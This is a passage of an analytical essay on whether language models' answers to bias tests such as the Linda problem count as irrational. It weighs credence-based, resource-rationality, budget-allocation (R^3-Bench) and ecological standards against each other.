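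When developers train a model on people's ratings and the ratings reward truthful answers, truth becomes part of what the model's internal states are for, and those states can be beliefs. Connecting a model to a camera, or training it on text selected for being true, might have the same effect. Coherence norms then apply, because contradictory beliefs can't all be true. A base model has no such reason to be coherent, because the text it is supposed to predict is full of contradictions. This argument assumes that the internal states represent the world, which some researchers deny.

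To apply the rules of probability, Hofweber and colleagues also need credences, or degrees of belief. A model's next-token probabilities concern words, whereas a credence concerns a whole statement. They connect the two by asking the model "Is it the case that *p*?" and adding up the probabilities of every way of agreeing, such as "yes", "sure" or "I couldn't agree more". They do the same for every way of disagreeing and ignore all other replies. The model's credence in *p* is then

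cr(*p*) = agree / (agree + disagree).

Suppose we ask a model whether Linda is a bank teller, and it assigns a total probability of 6 per cent to replies that agree, 54 per cent to replies that disagree and 40 per cent to replies that avoid the question. Excluding the evasive replies, its credence that she is a bank teller is 6/60, or 10 per cent. If the figures for "feminist bank teller" are 12, 48 and 40, its credence that she is a feminist bank teller is 20 per cent, which breaks the conjunction rule.

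The philosopher James Joyce argued in 1998 that anyone who aims at the truth should avoid this. One can measure the inaccuracy of a set of credences by squaring each one's distance from the truth (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one) and adding up the results. The table compares the model's credences with a coherent pair.

| What is true of Linda | Inaccuracy of 10% and 20% | Inaccuracy of 15% and 15% |
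|---|---|---|
| Not a bank teller | 0.050 | 0.045 |
| Bank teller but not a feminist | 0.850 | 0.745 |
| Feminist bank teller | 1.450 | 1.445 |

The coherent pair is more accurate whatever Linda does. Joyce's proof, like Leitgeb and Pettigrew's later one, covers every incoherent set of credences. A model that aims at the truth could therefore improve its credences without learning anything more about Linda.

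### Whether "yes" measures belief

This account is weakest where it infers belief from a "yes". Suppose training has doubled the odds that a model answers "yes" to any question. If the model would otherwise be evenly divided over a statement, its measured credence will be 67 per cent in the statement and 67 per cent in its opposite, when the two should add up to 100 per cent. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave that requirement out of their definition of credence, so they would count the violation against the model's rationality. But the cause may be a habit of agreeing that has nothing to do with the statement. A tester could cancel out the habit by asking the question both ways and averaging, but the average would also hide any real incoherence between the model's credences in a statement and its opposite.

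Hofweber and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition covers only the beliefs a model reveals in its answers, so it won't work for a model that can lie. They concede, too, that ratings connect a model to what the raters believe, which may not be true. For example, raters who found the conjunction more probable would reward a model for the wrong answer about Linda.

Hofweber and colleagues also describe a conflict of norms that makes incoherent answers hard to interpret. Even a model trained to be truthful first learned from text that contradicts itself. If its answers are inconsistent, it may have failed to be coherent or succeeded in learning its training text. To separate these explanations, Peter Hase and colleagues (2024) trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text with a controlled amount of contradiction, and its probabilities reflected how contradictory the text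 was. Hofweber and colleagues think this result largely supports the idea that norms of rationality affect models. The support seems weak, because a model that only predicted text would behave the same way.

Their view also covers less than many bias tests require. They argue that the Bayesian norm for updating beliefs does not yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a model. If so, the flight-booking and protein tests judged models by a norm that didn't apply to them. But a prompt that reports the result of an experiment seems a reasonable candidate for evidence, because the model's later answers depend on it and users expect them to.

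We also expect beliefs to guide decisions, so a number that predicted a model's reports but none of its decisions would be a poor candidate for a belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) estimates a model's underlying probability for each case from three kinds of probability report, then uses that estimate to predict 13 yes-or-no decisions. It also does the reverse, from decisions to reports.

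In another experiment, the same study generated five different passages of reasoning about each case and five numerical answers from each passage. This measures how much a stated probability depends on the particular passage of reasoning before it. If it depends heavily, a model that reasons before answering may have no settled credence to measure when it is asked the question.

### A reasoner with limited computation

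Resource rationality, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, judges a reasoner by how well it uses limited time and computation. Under this standard, the best available method is the one with the highest expected benefit after the time and computation it uses are counted against it, even if another method would give better answers.

Suppose a model has a 60 per cent chance of being right if it answers immediately and a 90 per cent chance if it reasons at length. If the longer answer costs 4.8 cents more, it is worthwhile only when a correct answer is worth more than 16 cents (4.8/0.3). The short answer may be the better choice for a casual question, even if its errors are all in the same direction, but it would be a bad choice for a medical question.

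This could excuse many biases, if models spend computation where it does the most good. *R^3-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do by giving models sets of six problems with a single budget for the whole set, so that effort spent on one problem left less for the others. The problems covered mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning. In one setting the budget limited how many tokens a model could write, and in the other how many actions a model with tools could take. Each budget was 20 or 80 per cent of what the same model used without a limit.

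The researchers also ran each problem separately at several budgets to measure how often the model solved it, then used these results to calculate the best way to divide the shared budget. For some of the models, the table compares the average number of mathematics problems solved without tools, out of six, with the number expected from the best division.

| Model | 20% budget: solved | 20% budget: best division | 80% budget: solved | 80% budget: best division |
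|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.34 | 3.94 | 3.94 | 5.08 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 3.54 | 3.70 | 4.32 | 5.06 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.72 | 1.28 | 2.52 | 2.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 4.30 | 4.18 | 4.96 |

Across six models and all the conditions, the best division beat the model's own result in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. This gap alone is not a fair measure of irrationality, because finding the best division requires knowing in advance how hard each problem will be for that model, which no reasoner knows when it starts.

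An equal split is a more modest alternative because it needs no such knowledge. With the larger budget and no tools, it beat the models' own division for three of the six models according to the paper's abstract, and for four according to its results section. But the equal split also had an advantage, because it received credit for a problem if any of the model's separate attempts had succeeded within a sixth of the budget. A model that solves a problem 30 per cent of the time has an 83 per cent chance of at least one success in five attempts, whereas in the shared test it had to succeed in that particular run.

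The share of output that models used on the first problem is better evidence of waste. Wang and colleagues ordered the problems randomly with respect to difficulty, so there was no reason to use more tokens on the first than on the last. Yet under the tight budget without tools, models used between 20.5 and 52.9 per cent of their output on the first problem, when an equal share would be about 17 per cent. All the models were less accurate on the sixth problem than on the first. They were given the total budget but no running count of the tokens they had used, which may explain some of this.

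Models with tools saw how much of the budget remained and could change their plans. Four of the six models substantially changed strategy in 38.5 to 63.4 per cent of runs, while GPT-5.5 and Tencent's Hy-3 never did. Requiring a model to look at every problem before returning to any raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programming score from 2.60 to 4.10 under the tight budget. The same rule lowered Hy-3's abstract reasoning score from 1.22 to 0.48, so no simple schedule suited every case.

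These results weaken the general argument that a model's shortcuts are a sensible way to save effort, since models often use the saved effort badly. A particular shortcut could still be sensible, because choosing a method for a single problem is a different skill from dividing effort between problems, and Wang and colleagues did not test how models choose methods.

### Whether more computation removes the error

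If a bias comes from saving computation, giving a model more should reduce it. The causal study by Dettki and colleagues varied computation mainly by asking models either for an immediate number or for step-by-step reasoning first. They also replaced meaningful names in some puzzles with random strings, and added irrelevant sentences to others. To test for consistency, the researchers checked whether a model's 11 answers fitted a single account of how the causes worked:

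P(effect) = 1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *m*₁)(1 − *m*₂).

Here *b* is the chance that something unmentioned produces the effect, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the strengths of the two causes. The formula leaves out the term for any cause that is absent. If *b* is 0.1 and both strengths are 0.8, the effect has a probability of 82 per cent with one cause present and 96 per cent with both. Dettki and colleagues estimated *b*, *m*₁ and *m*₂ from ten of a model's answers and used them to predict the eleventh.

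Step-by-step reasoning made these predictions more accurate, especially when the puzzle contained irrelevant text. Distracting sentences also made many models worse at judging one cause less likely after learning of the other, and reasoning largely restored this ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers hardly changed across the conditions. For the models that did change, the errors seem to depend on how much computation went into the answer. But the study did not compare the improvement with the extra computation it required, so it can't show whether answering immediately was a reasonable way to save computation.

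Qian and He's *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) defines irrationality more broadly, as the gap in value between a model's answers and the best answers, judged by the goals its developers trained it to pursue. They found that longer reasoning narrowed the gap with diminishing returns, and that combining several answers to the same question also narrowed it. But for mathematics and code, they assumed that a rational reasoner would always be right. The gap is then the model's error rate, so a model that finds a problem too hard counts as irrational. Wang and colleagues avoid this by comparing each model with what it has already shown it can do.

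### A tool in a particular setting

Ecological rationality judges a way of reasoning by how well it works in the environment where someone uses it. Gigerenzer points out that a biased predictor can be better than an unbiased one. Suppose one predictor is right on average but typically misses by 4 units, so its average squared error is 16. Another predicts 2 units too high on average but typically varies by only 2 units around that average, so its average squared error is 2² + 2², or 8. The second predictor is more accurate despite its bias, as long as the environment stays the same.

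GPT-4's preference for likely sentences can be defended as a way of correcting mistakes in the input. McCoy and colleagues note that people do something similar, often taking "The mother gave the candle the daughter" to mean that the daughter received the candle. This habit helps with everyday messages, where strange wording is usually a slip, but it causes errors in a cipher or a legal document, where the exact words matter.

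For a language model, the environment could be its training text, the questions people send it or the test itself. Almost any shortcut will look bad on a test of trick questions, and someone defending the shortcut can usually imagine a setting where it works. A claim that a bias is ecologically rational therefore needs evidence about the setting where people use the model, such as how often their questions resemble the test item and the consequences of a wrong answer.

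Browning and Theunissen (2026), in *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, suggest a way to handle so many standards. They compare the strange behaviour of language models to a problem faced by social scientists who study other cultures and must decide whether a puzzling practice is irrational or whether they have failed to understand it. They recommend the pragmatic, pluralist approaches that social scientists developed for such cases, and think these also help to identify behaviour that really is irrational and that we can explain better in non-rational terms.

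Under a pluralist approach to bias tests, the choice of standard would depend on why someone wants the score. An engineer looking for the cause of an error needs to know how the model was trained, while a patient asking for advice needs to know whether the answer is reliable. When GPT-3 answered that a cab might be black in a city with no black cabs, examining its training text was probably more useful than looking for its reasons.

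This flexibility lets a researcher choose the standard that gives the verdict they prefer, which is what Elqayam and Evans accused psychologists of doing. To prevent this, the researcher would have to say what the model is for before seeing its answers.

### The Linda answer under each view

Suppose an assistant trained to be truthful receives the original Linda question and answers that she is more probably a feminist bank teller.

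If the assistant is treated as a stand-in for a person, its answer to the Linda problem is biased if the same answer from a student would be. The student could defend the answer by claiming to have read "bank teller" or "probable" differently than intended, and the same defense is open to the assistant. The defense fails for either of them if they choose the conjunction again in a bet whose wording rules out those readings.

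The assistant's answer is a good guess about what a student would write. That would justify the answer if it came from a base model completing a page of students' answers, but not if it came from an assistant whose user asked about Linda.

If the assistant has beliefs, the conjunction rule applies to them, but this one answer doesn't show that it has broken the rule. Choosing between two statements does not reveal a credence in either. A tester would have to ask about each statement separately, compare the results, and rule out a general tendency to say "yes". A base model could fail the same test without being irrational, if Hofweber and colleagues are right that it has no beliefs that need to be coherent.

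Limited computation does little to justify a language model's answer that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, since it takes only a sentence to note that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. It is a better justification when the model must reply with a single word than when it can write out its reasoning. How the answer is used matters more. The answer does no harm, and may even be useful, if someone wants to know which description suits Linda better. But a program that uses it to choose between two bets at the same price will place the worse bet.
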